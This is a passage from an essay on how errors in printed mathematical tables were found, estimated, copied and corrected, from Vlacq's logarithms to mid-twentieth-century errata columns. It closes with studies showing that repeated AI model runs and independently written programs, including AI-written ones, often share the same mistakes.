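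Some existing typesetting machines ran from punched paper tape. Columbia University Computing History's *The Naval Observatory Table Printer* explains that these did not reduce errors, because somebody had to punch the tape at a keyboard and the chance of a wrong figure was as high as before. In 1941 Eckert specified a typewriter that had bold and small figures and was driven by the same cards as the calculation. IBM delivered it in 1945, and it produced the almanacs from 1946.

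Eckert also used machines to proofread. Operators punched a new set of cards from the final page proofs, and a machine compared them with the original cards. This is stricter than ordinary proofreading because the operator works only from the proof, whereas a proofreader with the copy beside them may see the figure they expect. A punching error causes only a false alarm. A misprint gets through only if the operator misreads it as the correct figure, which might happen with a badly printed 3 or 8.

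Comparing cards cannot reveal a wrong value on the original cards, because the machine would print that value and the operator would punch it again. To find such errors, the office took differences of the data up to the sixth order.

Some editions of the *Air Almanac* ran to nearly 200,000 copies, and Columbia University Computing History says that nobody ever reported an error. This is strong evidence against large errors, which could have caused the loss of an aircraft and its crew. It is weaker evidence against errors of one unit in the last figure, which a navigator taking a sight from a moving aircraft would be unlikely to notice.

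### Estimating what the readers missed

The mathematician George Pólya published a way to estimate how many errors remain after proofreading in "Probabilities in Proofreading" (1976), which can help an editor decide whether to pay for another reading. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the idea to an exercise in William Feller's probability textbook and to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekar, whose formula demographers use to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths.

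Comparing two independent readings of the same proof gives an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose the first reader finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 20 errors on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34. The first reader caught 20 of the 24 errors the second reader found, or five in six. If the first reader caught the same share of all the errors, the proof had 36 in total, and two are still in it.

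In general, let M be the unknown total, and let p and q be the chances that the first and second readers catch any given error. The first reader finds about A = pM errors and the second about B = qM. If they work independently, about C = pqM are on both lists. Then AB/C is about M, and the number that both have missed is

AB/C − (A + B − C) = (A − C)(B − C)/C,

which here is (10 × 4)/20 = 2.

Chance alone makes this a rough guide. With 36 errors and these two readers, the number that both miss would average 2 but vary between 0 and 4 about 95 percent of the time. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that the percentage error in the estimated total tends to shrink as the number of errors grows. The guarantee is loose, however. For two readers this good, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 10 percent of the true total, in 95 cases out of 100, only if the text contains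 at least about 38,000 errors.

A worse problem is the assumption that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose a table has 40 easy errors, which each reader catches nine times in ten, and 20 hard ones, which each reader catches one time in ten. On average the results are:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the table | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by each reader | 36 | 2 | 38 |
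| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.2 | 32.6 |
| Missed by both | 0.4 | 16.2 | 16.6 |

The formula gives (5.4 × 5.4)/32.6, or about 0.9 errors missed, but the real number is 16.6. The readers' lists overlap heavily because both readers have found the same easy errors. In the formula, a heavy overlap implies that the readers are good at finding errors of every kind.

AB/C is also smaller than M whenever the errors that are hard for one reader tend to be hard for the other. C is then larger than pqM, where p and q are now each reader's average success rate. If the two readers have opposite weaknesses, C is too small and the estimate is too high. That could happen if one is good at spotting swapped digits and the other at spotting misplaced lines.

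More readings make this kind of overconfidence worse because they remove the easy errors first. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, compares the number of errors that remain with the number expected if all are equally easy to find. With readings that catch 90 percent of errors on average, the actual number is about twice the expected number after two readings and 11 or 22 times the expected number after four, depending on how much the errors vary in difficulty. A table that starts with 1,000 errors would therefore have one or two left after four readings, rather than the expected 0.1.

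Software engineers have tried estimates of this kind on real inspections of documents with a known number of defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Tierney suggests sorting errors into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. For a table, that could mean separate estimates for wrong leading figures and wrong last figures.

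Sorting does not help with errors that neither reader can find. If the proof in the first example also contained ten errors copied from the book that both readers use for comparison, they would still find 30 and 24 errors, with 20 in common. The estimate of the errors remaining would still be 2, but the actual number would be 12.

Babbage's counts also lead to an estimate of remaining errors that is far too low. Readers corrected his proofs between readings, so there are no overlapping lists to compare, but a rough estimate is still possible. They found 32 errors before the plates were made and 8 afterwards. If each stage caught the same share of the errors then present, that share was three-quarters, and between two and three errors should have been left in the whole table. The later check found 452 beyond 100,000.

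## Comparing a new table with older ones

Babbage's readers compared his proofs with six older tables. Lardner calls such comparison one of the tests that table-makers used most often. Any older table can reveal a compositor's mistakes, even the one the compositor was copying, because a wrong piece of type makes the proof differ from it.

Errors of calculation are harder to catch by comparing tables. The usual reasoning was that if two tables agreed on an entry, it must be right, because people who compute separately are very unlikely to make the same mistake. This reasoning fails if the second maker copied the first table, because the two will then agree on its mistakes too.

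### Briggs, Vlacq and their successors

According to Campbell-Kelly, every table of base-10 logarithms published for nearly 300 years derived from two books. The English mathematician Henry Briggs published the first in 1624, giving the logarithms of 1 to 20,000 and of 90,000 to 100,000 to fourteen decimals. Vlacq's table of 1628 filled the gap and cut all the entries to ten decimals.

Vlacq was mainly the publisher. Roegel's *Vlacq's tables in Chinese* (2012) names Ezechiel de Decker as the man who computed the table. LOCOMAT's *The LORIA Collection of Mathematical Tables* notes that Vlacq reprinted De Decker's 1627 tables without mentioning him.

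The 70,000 new logarithms were less reliable than Briggs's. Edward Sang, a Scottish mathematician who later recalculated some of them, explains why in *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (1874). The calculation ran to only twelve places, which left two guard figures, and the method had no built-in check.

Later makers corrected this table instead of replacing it, because a new calculation was so much work. Sang first thought of making one in about 1824, and more than once he took up the project and then dropped it "in alarm at its magnitude". A new calculation would also have introduced new errors, whereas users had already found some of the old ones. Babbage also had less reason to start again because Prony's manuscripts in Paris seemed likely to make all the existing tables redundant. These choices were sensible, but they left no second calculation in print to compare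 with the first.

### Six shared errors

Babbage found the same six wrong entries in several seemingly unrelated tables while preparing his own table for the Irish survey. He described the errors in *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms*, a short paper for the Astronomical Society in March 1827.

According to Lardner, all six errors appeared in thirteen tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, two from Paris, and one each from Gouda, Avignon, Berlin and Florence. Only Vega's tables and the later printings of Callet's were free of them. The earliest book with the errors was Vlacq's.

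The ten-figure values below come from Roegel's list. The last two columns show the effect of shortening them to seven figures.

| Number | Vlacq's entry | Correct entry | Vlacq's, to seven figures | Correct, to seven figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,626 | 4.3913939751 | 4.3913938751 | 4.3913940 | 4.3913939 |
| 38,962 | 4.5906413420 | 4.5906412420 | 4.5906413 | 4.5906412 |
| 57,628 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335475 | 4.7606336 | 4.7606335 |
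| 57,629 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606410836 | 4.7606410 | 4.7606411 |
| 63,747 | 4.8044597412 | 4.8044597512 | 4.8044597 | 4.8044598 |
| 67,951 | 4.8321958424 | 4.8321958524 | 4.8321958 | 4.8321959 |

All six entries are wrong by one unit in the seventh figure. When a logarithm is converted back into a number, an error of that size changes 57,628 to about 57,628.01, so few users would have noticed. The errors probably lasted long enough for Babbage to trace them because they did little harm. The first is the old misprint that Babbage's proofreaders briefly copied into his table.

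### An error in a figure that later tables left out

Vlacq's seventh decimal is wrong in the first two rows, while the mistake in the other four is in the eighth decimal, which a seven-figure table omits.

In Vlacq's entries for 57,628 and 57,629, displaced type swapped an 8 and a 4. The first entry ends in 35875 instead of 35475. A table-maker shortening it to seven decimals drops 875 and, because this is more than 500, raises the preceding 5 to 6. With the correct digits, 475, the 5 would have stayed the same. The second entry ends in 10436 instead of 10836, so the table-maker drops 436 and leaves the preceding 0 unchanged when it should have become 1. Lardner counted sixteen seven-figure tables with these errors, although none of them prints either of the misplaced digits.

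Most errors in the dropped figures do not change the figures that are kept. An error of four units in the eighth decimal will change the seventh about four times in ten, and an error of one unit in the tenth will change it about once in a thousand. Vlacq's table therefore probably had many more errors than the seven-figure tables inherited. Shorter tables inherited fewer still, and none of the six errors would affect a five-figure table. Sang says that Lalande's five-figure table had been in use for seventy years without anyone finding a mistake in it.

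Differencing would have exposed the displaced type. In units of the tenth decimal, the first differences around the two lines should be 75362, 75361 and 75360. With the 8 and the 4 exchanged, they are 75762, 74561 and 75760. Vlacq also printed a column of differences beside the logarithms. If Lardner is right that the type moved during printing, the correct difference was probably still in that column, and a copyist who added it to the entry above would have noticed the discrepancy.

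### The Chinese tables

Babbage then looked for the same errors in a table whose source he did not know. The Royal Society had a set of logarithms printed in Chinese characters, with no title page, preface or mention of any other work. It contained all six errors, and Babbage concluded that someone had copied it from Vlacq.

This was a good test because Babbage had picked the six entries before he opened the Chinese volumes. In the earlier notation, if Vlacq's entry is wrong, an unrelated table will have the same wrong value with a probability of about c + p × q. Even if 5 percent of errors have a common cause, this is only about one in twenty, so the chance that all six match is about one in 64 million. The real chance must be smaller still, since another printer is unlikely to have displaced the same two pieces of type.

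Matching correct entries would have told Babbage almost nothing, because any two good tables agree on nearly every line.

Roegel found the same pattern in the companion volume of logarithms of sines and tangents. He compared the last two digits of nineteen sines between 0°3′ and 0°57′. Twelve of these are wrong in Vlacq's trigonometric table of 1633, and the Chinese volume has the same wrong digits in all twelve. He thinks Jesuit missionaries in Beijing made the tables or supervised the work, and that the printing dates from 1721 or shortly before. He points out that Babbage could have learned the source without comparing the tables, because Vega had described the Beijing edition in 1794 as a reprint of Vlacq.

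A shared error proves a connection between two tables, but does not always identify the original. Briggs's table has a misprint in the logarithm of 80. Vlacq copied it, and it passed from his table to the Chinese set. That misprint alone might suggest that the Chinese makers used Briggs. The six errors are better evidence that they used Vlacq, because all six lie between 20,000 and 90,000, where Briggs's table has no entries.

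### The errors that Vega kept

Sang showed that Vega's ten-figure table of 1794 was not an independent check, though it was easy to mistake for one because it had none of the six errors and came with a long list of corrections to Vlacq.

By 1874 Sang had calculated the logarithms of all numbers from 100,000 to 320,000 to fifteen places. The logarithm of 200,710 has the same decimals as that of 20,071, so he could use every tenth entry between 200,000 and 300,000 to check one of Vlacq's. In those 10,000 entries he found 42 errors in Vlacq's table. Two were misprints, and the other 40 were off by one in the tenth and last decimal. If the rest of Vlacq's new logarithms were equally accurate, the full set would contain nearly 300 errors.

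Sang then looked up the same 42 entries in Vega and found all 40 end-figure errors and one of the two misprints. If two unrelated tables each had 40 errors scattered at random over 10,000 entries, they would share only 0.16 wrong entries on average.

However, end-figure errors are more likely where the true value lies almost exactly halfway between two possible entries, because two people with too few guard figures may both round it the wrong way. Sang's fifteen-place values show how often this could have happened. In 16 of the 40 cases, the true value is within a tenth of a unit of the halfway point between the right entry and Vlacq's. In the other 24 it is further away, and the entry for 21,795 is too high by 1.46 units. Those 24 are very hard to explain except by copying.

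Vega also overlooked some errors that he could have found without any new calculation. Six of the 40 are in the logarithms of numbers ending in 0, whose decimals also appear elsewhere in the same table. For example, the logarithm of 20,280 ends in 79506, while that of 2,028 correctly ends in 79507. Vega also seems not to have added up Vlacq's differences throughout the table to remove the misprints, although people generally believed that he had. Sang found that the differences beside the surviving misprint, in the logarithm of 26,728, were correct, so adding them up would have exposed it.

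Sang acknowledges that Vega had never claimed to have made a new calculation. Vega's table was an improved copy, so the absence of the six errors meant only that someone had corrected them. Comparing another table with Vega's could reveal an error that Vega had fixed, but not one that he had left uncorrected.

None of the 42 errors changes the seventh decimal, so the many people who used seven-figure tables could not have found them. Differencing would not have helped much with the 40 end-figure errors. Finding them took a new calculation with more decimals.

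### How slowly corrections spread

J. W. L. Glaisher, of Trinity College, Cambridge, read his paper *On the Progress to Accuracy of Logarithmic Tables* to the Royal Astronomical Society in December 1872. In 1873 he published results from it for actuaries in *On Errors in Tables of Logarithms of Numbers*. He thought the results would particularly interest them because of recent correspondence about Sang's tables.

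Sang offered a copy of his new seven-figure table to anyone who could find an error in it. Dr A. W. Whitcom of Milwaukee pointed out that the logarithm of 52,943 was wrong in the last place. Sang replied in *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms* (1872) that he had calculated only the entries above 100,000 himself. He traced the error to Vlacq's table, which had 85868 instead of 85468.

The mistake is again an 8 instead of a 4 in the eighth decimal, so the seven-figure entry is rounded to 0.7238086 rather than 0.7238085. The error had lasted 244 years and appeared in John Newton's eight-figure table of 1658 and in the tables of Sherwin, Taylor, Callet, Hutton, Babbage and Robert Shortrede.

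Babbage's proofreaders could hardly have caught the error, because the tables of Callet, Hutton and Taylor all had the same wrong figure as his proof. Vega's table presumably had it too; otherwise, the proofreaders missed the difference each time they compared that page with Vega's.

Anyone with Vlacq's table could have found the error, since 52,943 is 11 × 4,813:

log 4,813 + log 11 = 3.6824158617 + 1.0413926852 = 4.7238085469

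This is one unit too high in the tenth decimal because of rounding, but it clearly disagrees with Vlacq's 4.7238085868. The same test fails with seven-figure logarithms, because the sum 3.6824159 + 1.0413927 = 4.7238086 matches the wrong entry. A careful user who tried it would have become more confident in the wrong value.

Errors corrected in one table sometimes persisted in later ones. Vega's 1794 edition was free of the six common errors, but a table published in London in 1822 still had them. A correction helped later table makers only if they copied from a corrected book or checked their own tables against one.

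### Working out where a table came from

A table-maker therefore needed to know how the older tables were related before taking their agreement as evidence. Title pages and prefaces were unreliable on this point. Vlacq had left out De Decker's name, and the Chinese set had no title page. John Newton complained of Vlacq's "corrupt and imperfect copy" and described a method of computing logarithms as if he had used it himself, but Sang found that Newton had copied Vlacq's misprints.

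Shared errors are better evidence of copying. If an older table has several of Vlacq's known misprints, its maker almost certainly used Vlacq or one of his successors. But a table with none of them may still have been copied from a corrected edition, as Vega's case shows. The most useful errors are those that nobody had listed when the table came out, because its maker could not have removed them using someone else's errata. Sang found 40 such errors in the end figures of Vega's table, which linked it to Vlacq's.

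Tables known to be copies should together count as one calculation. For the logarithm of 57,628, nineteen European tables and the Chinese set had the wrong value, while Vega and the later Callet had the right one, so a table-maker who followed the majority would have chosen the wrong figure. The New York project's comparison with Thompson's table was a much better check than agreement among these tables, because Thompson had made a new calculation.

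It is also possible to settle a disagreement without counting tables. Since 57,628 is 4 × 14,407, its logarithm is twice that of 2 plus that of 14,407. Both numbers are in the part that Briggs had calculated to fourteen decimals, before anyone worked on the gap. To ten decimals, the sum is

0.6020599913 + 4.1585735562 = 4.7606335475,

which agrees with the minority.

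## Errors that reached print

None of these checks caught everything, and users went on finding mistakes in tables for decades after publication. Most of the evidence comes from errata, which are published lists of known errors and their corrections. Errata include only errors that somebody noticed, so a table as first printed had more. But owners could write the corrections into their copies, so a long list does not prove that users were still being misled.

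### Lardner's counts

For his 1834 article, Lardner took forty volumes at random from a private library of 140 and added up the errors that their own errata acknowledged. The total was more than 3,700, or about 93 per volume. He also gave counts for particular tables, most of which the Board of Longitude had paid for:

| Table | Errors | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Hutton's table of products | About 40 on one page | Somebody recomputed the page |
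| *Requisite Tables*, first edition, which navigators used with the *Almanac* | More than 1,000 | One person found them |
| Tables for correcting observed distances of the Moon from stars | More than 1,100 | Seven pages of errata followed the tables |
| Solar and lunar tables used to compute the *Almanac* | More than 500 | Francis Baily found them |

Differencing would have exposed isolated errors in Hutton's products, since the multiples of any number rise by equal steps. Forty errors on one page suggest that nobody took differences there. This count does not establish the error rate for the whole book, because Lardner does not explain why someone chose that page, and it may already have looked unreliable.

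The 500 errors Baily found probably mattered more than their number suggests, because both of Maskelyne's computers worked from the same books, and a comparer could not have caught a mistake that both took from those books.

The historian Doron Swade, who wrote *Automatic Computation*, thinks Lardner's emphasis on errors came from showmanship. Early in 1834 Lardner lectured on Babbage's engine in the industrial cities of northern England. His hosts thought the subject too hard for a popular audience, so he played down the mathematics and emphasized the scandal of faulty tables. Lardner's article was a write-up of these lectures. Swade also objects that Lardner ignored how tables became more accurate over decades of use, as readers reported errors and publishers corrected them.

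The objection to the 3,700 errors is fair, since an owner could have corrected all of them by hand. Lardner also argued that each known error must imply a great many unknown ones, but his figures cannot prove this. Still, users found and corrected some errors much later than others. One of Vlacq's errors lasted 244 years, and about 450 end-figure errors in the last part of Babbage's table remained in the twentieth century.

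Lardner does not give the sizes of the errors, so it is hard to judge from the counts how much harm they did. An error of one minute of arc in a lunar distance could put a ship's calculated position off by about 30 nautical miles, but an error of one second by only half a mile. The 1,100 errors in the lunar-distance tables could have been of either size. If a ship ran aground, the captain would rarely have known whether to blame the table, the sextant or his own observation.

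### Taylor's errata

A comparison with an unpublished French manuscript of similar tables revealed the nineteen errors in Michael Taylor's logarithms. The comparison was unusually good because neither author had used the other's work. The French calculator heard of Taylor's tables only after finishing his own, and then decided not to publish them. Babbage later bought the manuscript at the sale of the astronomer Delambre's books. Thomas Young directed the comparison, and the *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 published the errors, forty years after Taylor's tables had appeared.

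A second formula would have caught all nineteen errors. The logarithms of an angle's tangent and cotangent add up to a round number, so their last four figures should add up to 10,000. Six of the eight wrong tangents and cotangents fail this test. The other two are at 23° 48′ 19″, where Taylor's table has 6087 and 3913 instead of 5987 and 4013. Both pairs add up to 10,000, so Taylor's computer had probably found one value by subtracting the other from the round number. There was probably only one carrying mistake here, although Lardner counted two.

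Subtracting the logarithm of the cosine from the logarithm of the sine gives the logarithm of the tangent. This test exposes the remaining pair and the eleven errors in the sines and cosines.

Corrections could also contain errors. The 1832 list placed one error at the cosine of 4° 18′ 3″. The *Almanac* for 1833 changed this to 14° 18′ 2″. Lardner said this was a new mistake and that the 1836 volume would need an "Erratum of the Erratum of the Errata" to change the angle to 14° 18′ 3″. He presented the episode as proof that people could not produce accurate tables without machines.

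But Lardner seems to have been wrong about the second correction. The errata replace the final figures 3398 with 3298. With the customary 10 added, the logarithm of the cosine is 9.9863298 at 14° 18′ 2″ and 9.9863292 at 14° 18′ 3″. If Lardner copied the figures correctly, 3298 belongs to 14° 18′ 2″, as printed in the 1833 *Almanac*, and his own correction would have sent readers to the wrong line.

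### A journal for errata

Corrections often appeared far from the tables they corrected, in almanacs, book reviews or loose slips. In January 1943 the US National Research Council started a quarterly journal, *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*. In *Introductory* (1943), its editor, R. C. Archibald, called it a "clearing-house" for information about tables. The journal had a regular section of numbered errata notices, which reached number 161 in October 1949 and 295 in 1960.

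These notices are much better evidence than Lardner's totals, because they usually give both the wrong value and the right one, and sometimes explain how the error was found. Readers can often work out from them which check would have caught the error.

In 1947 Comrie reported two errors in J. T. Peters's ten-figure logarithms of 1922, in a column of *Mathematical Tables—Errata*. The logarithm of 93,748 began with 0.974 instead of 0.971, enough to put a product out by 0.7 percent. Another logarithm had a wrong fifth decimal. Comrie found the errors by comparing the table with proofs of a new six-figure one. Peters had taken great trouble over the tenth decimal, and Comrie was very surprised by such large errors. Differencing the printed pages would have exposed both immediately.

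S. A. Joffe checked a Soviet table of Bessel functions by differencing. In the 1953 errata column, he listed errors at about forty arguments. He left out another three dozen values that were wrong by one unit in the last place.

G. W. Spenceley reported that a whole column of his own *Smithsonian Elliptic Functions Tables* (1947) was wrong, and printed 90 replacement values. He did not give the cause. Differencing would probably have missed the error, because one wrong constant could have spoiled every entry while leaving the column smooth. The last entry is a standard value that was already in older tables, so looking it up could have exposed the mistake.

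Two columns can also agree because the computer calculated one from the other. J. W. Wrench, in *Mathematical Tables-Errata* (1946), corrected a function value in H. T. Davis's 1935 tables from 84.0779 to 84.0595. Davis also printed the logarithm of each value, and for this one he gave the logarithm of the incorrect 84.0779. On the same page, another value appeared as 401.552 instead of 401.532. Wrench did not correct its logarithm, so this error probably arose after the logarithm was calculated, during copying or typesetting.

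Earle Buckingham's *Manual of Gear Design* (1935) contained errors that several checks would have caught, according to a notice in the July 1943 errata column. Buckingham printed the first differences of his cotangents, but second differences would have revealed five wrong values. His table of fractions had 27 errors. Adding the entries for pairs such as 13/61 and 48/61, which should total exactly 1, would have exposed them.

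Buckingham's conversion of degrees to radians is a worse case because he apparently noticed the problem. One degree is 0.0174532925 radians, but he used 0.01745329, which loses a quarter of a unit in the eighth decimal for every degree. The total at 18° revealed the mistake, because it should be π/10 and his was about 4.5 units too low. Instead of starting again with guard figures, he raised the last four entries by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. This avoided a sudden jump in the differences, which made the error harder for anyone else to find by differencing. He then carried on adding the same shortened number, and by 45° the error had grown to more than seven units.

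### End-figure errors

Many of the errors reported in these notices were only one or a few units in the last place. Archibald examined tables of the F distribution, which statisticians use to judge whether differences between groups could be due to chance. He found at least 55 last-figure errors on one page of the table in George Snedecor's 1940 textbook, and suspected about 200 across its four pages. Seven of the 55 also appeared in R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates's 1938 statistical tables, so the two tables probably had a common source.

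One shared error gave the one-percent point of F as 99.01 instead of 99.00. For this entry, the chance of exceeding a value F is exactly 1/(1 + F), so the correct value is 99. One line of algebra is enough to check this, but the error would hardly ever have changed a statistician's conclusion. Gertrude Cox reported a much larger error in Fisher and Yates, where 4,496,388 had lost its first digit and was printed as 496,388. Each counts as one error in a list of errata, regardless of its size.

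Comparison with another table was a common way to find small errors, but it could not reveal errors that both tables shared. F. W. Hoffman checked the eight-figure sines of Hudson and Mills (1941) against a US Coast and Geodetic Survey table. Where they differed, he consulted a third table and then calculated the value to fifteen places. He found 32 errors in the last figure. Archibald and D. H. Lehmer then used older fifteen-figure tables and found three more, at 10° 31′, 32° 36′ and 48° 15′. The Survey's table had errors at the same three angles, which is presumably why Hoffman missed them.

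End-figure errors could last for decades. In 1960, Charles Sexton reported in *Table Errata* that Carl Burrau's seven-figure table of 1907 had 65 values of the exponential function between 8.000 and 9.210 that were wrong by one unit in the last figure. That is about one entry in 19, so Burrau may have rounded from values with only one extra figure, as Ageton did.

The best evidence on the harm done by printed errors comes from J. Y. Dreisonstok's navigation tables for ships and aircraft, which the US Hydrographic Office published. C. H. Smiley reported that checking two columns of the 1942 edition against a punched-card recomputation at the Ladd Observatory revealed 2,892 errors, more than twice as many as Lardner gave for any single work. Of these, 2,689, or 93 percent, were of only one unit in the last place, and most navigators would never have noticed any of the errors. The largest could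 have put a position out by about 4.4 nautical miles, but Smiley thought this would probably not happen in ordinary navigation.

### The Brandenburg cotangent

Comrie knew of one wrong cotangent for years but could not keep it out of print. Brandenburg's seven-figure tables gave the cotangent of 2° 46′ 32″ as 20.62694 instead of 20.62684. Comrie marked the error in his copy of the 1923 edition and presumably told Brandenburg about it, but the long list of corrections that Brandenburg prepared in 1927 did not include it.

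The error remained in the 1931 edition. Comrie marked it again but left it out of the list of errors in his published review. Brandenburg listed it in 1932, but then repeated the wrong value in his new six-figure table the same year. Comrie's proofreaders examined that table and missed the error. Alexander Katz of Jerusalem finally pointed it out to Comrie, who described the episode in the 1947 column.

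Successive cotangents in this part of the table fall by about 207 units in the fifth decimal, but the wrong digit makes one fall 197 and the next 217. Anyone taking first differences could have seen this without a second table, whereas proofreaders had to notice a single 9 in place of an 8. Comrie's office relied on differencing, but his proofreaders presumably only read this table or compared it with another.

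Brandenburg also printed an inaccurate value of e, the base of natural logarithms. He calculated it by adding 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! and so on, but stopped after 1/20!. The next term is about two units in the twentieth decimal, so only the first nineteen of the thirty places he printed were correct. Underneath, he printed Euler's value, which was correct to 23 places, and apparently suggested that Euler was wrong.

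### The Mathematical Tables Project's record

Published errata notices record errors in the publications of the Mathematical Tables Project, although according to NSA "few, if any, errors were ever found" in them. The first volume of the National Research Council's *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation* (1943–45) lists ten notices about the Project's tables. The contents of the 1948–49 volume include two more under the name of the Computation Laboratory, which the Project had become by then. One notice from 1947 and another from 1953 bring the total to at least fourteen.

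The number of corrections in a notice varied widely, so the fourteen notices are not a count of errors. The notices of 1947 and 1953 each correct a single value, while Smiley's has thousands of corrections.

The 1947 error was in a table of tangents and cotangents, which gave the tangent of 1.5708 radians as −27,224.18084 instead of −272,241.80841. The digits are nearly all correct, but the decimal point is one place too far left, so somebody probably made a mistake when copying the value or laying out the page. Differencing would not help here, because the tangent rises to infinity and returns from minus infinity between 1.5707 and 1.5708. Multiplying the tangent by its cotangent would have revealed the error, because the product should be 1 but is about 0.1 with the printed value.

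The 1953 error was in the fourth volume of the natural logarithms, whose totals the workers had checked carefully. The logarithm was right, but the argument beside it was printed as 9.2834 instead of 9.8234. Someone had swapped two digits in a column that should have increased by 0.0001 on each line. Differencing the logarithms or adding them in tens could not find this error, because neither check used the printed arguments. Most users would have recognized the misprint from the lines above and below.

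NSA's claim that there were "few" errors is therefore believable but unproven. Neither of these two errors looks like a calculation mistake, and the comparison with Thompson's table had found none in about 80,000 logarithms. The number of notices may also depend partly on how many people used the Project's tables. NSA puts the Project's output at 28 volumes, and a rarely used table could contain many unreported errors.

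### Users as the last check

J. A. Macdonald of Victoria, Australia, reported the wrong tangent, and Yvonne Settle of the Midwest Research Institute in Kansas City reported the wrong argument. The misprinted argument took twelve years to reach the errata column. Users like these cost the publisher nothing, and they tested entries that had already passed every check in the office. But they tested only the lines they looked up, and were far more likely to notice a misplaced decimal point than a last figure wrong by one.

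Some table-makers offered rewards to get more reports of errors. Vega reportedly promised a gold ducat for each error in his tables, and Sang and Brandenburg made offers of their own. A reward gives people a reason to search lines they would never have used, but they may still lack the means to find some kinds of error. Sang found 40 wrong last figures in Vega's table only through a new calculation.

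A reward for reporting errors also achieves little if the table maker does not act on the report. Brandenburg had the correct cotangent in his errata and still printed the wrong value. Whoever prepared the six-figure table probably worked from the old book without checking the errata.

After Pitiscus recomputed the first 86 pages of the *Opus Palatinum*, the publisher replaced them in the copies still in stock, but many uncorrected copies were already in circulation. J. C. Schulze used one from the Berlin Academy's library for his 1778 collection of tables and reprinted the whole faulty part, 171 years after the correction. Lardner advises buyers to check page 7, where the words *basis* and *hypothenusa* are swapped by mistake in the corrected version but not in the faulty original.

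Other corrections never reached the table-makers who needed them. The logarithm of 1.1275 is 0.05211655054999814 to seventeen decimals, so its entry in a ten-figure table should end in 505. But if the value is first rounded to fourteen decimals, its last four figures become 5000, and someone working from it would round up to 506. J. W. L. Glaisher published the correct rounding in 1872, and an earlier owner of Michael Taylor's copy of Vlacq had already corrected the entry by hand. Peters still printed 506 in 1922. He had listed the entries that needed fifteen or sixteen decimals to round correctly, but missed this one.

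New editions also repeated the mistakes of old ones. Sexton found eight errors in a table in the 1948 edition of Philip Morse's *Vibration and Sound*, all of which had been in the 1936 edition. A 1957 collection of formulas and tables by Ryshik and Gradstein had errors that Wrench traced to works in its bibliography. Some of its wrong values had been in every earlier edition, although Johann Heinrich Lambert had published the exact fractions for two of its tables in 1770. Wrench recalculated all of Lambert's values and found no mistakes.

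The journal made this less likely by giving table-makers one place to look before they copied anything. *An index of mathematical tables*, by Fletcher, Miller and Rosenhead, also had a separate part on errors. Neither could change the books people already owned, and corrections could take a long time to appear. Smith's *Table errata* (1983) was still correcting a handbook of mathematical functions that the US National Bureau of Standards had published in 1964.

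The people who compiled errata made mistakes too. Brandenburg's 1932 list of 18 errors had a misprint in one of its corrections. The journal's second errata column, *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943), needed three corrections, in 1943, 1946 and 1948.

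## When agreement between AI systems counts as evidence

Users of printed tables corrected errors over decades, but AI systems produce results too quickly for that. People who use these systems therefore often rely on a form of duplicate computation. They run the same system several times, or ask a second one to repeat or review the work, and accept the results that agree. A second run costs far less than a second human computer did, but both runs can still contain the same mistake.

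### Asking one model again

Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write an answer piece by piece. They usually choose each piece partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Taking the most common answer from many runs removes slips that occur in only a few.

Asking one model the same question many times does not remove an error that it makes nearly every time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random scatter from consistent error in small models' rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered around that model's own average almost independently, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. (A correlation of 0 means that two quantities do not rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly.) But the average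 errors of two different models on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.65, after allowing for a few extreme questions. If a model's estimates centre on three times the true value, averaging a hundred runs will give a steady answer that is three times too large, and a second model's answer may well be too high too.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected by asking a model each question 50 times. For about three-quarters of the difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its runs. In 48 percent of those cases, that answer was wrong. A smaller version of the model gave consistent answers less often but was slightly more accurate. For every model tested, agreement was on average a weak sign that an answer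 was right.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers had already tried duplicate computation on programs. Several teams wrote the same program separately, and a voting system took the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to determine from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when their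 individual failure rates predicted only about 126 such tests if failures were independent.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and some of these were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer allowed for only one of these cases. As with the star χ Cephei, careful people working separately made mistakes at the same step. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes the individual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

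In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected. Using different programming languages did not reduce shared failures much. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

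The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), that circle has a radius of 2.5, but a radius of 2 is enough. If the given radius is 2.2, programs with this fault all give the same wrong answer, that the points do not fit.

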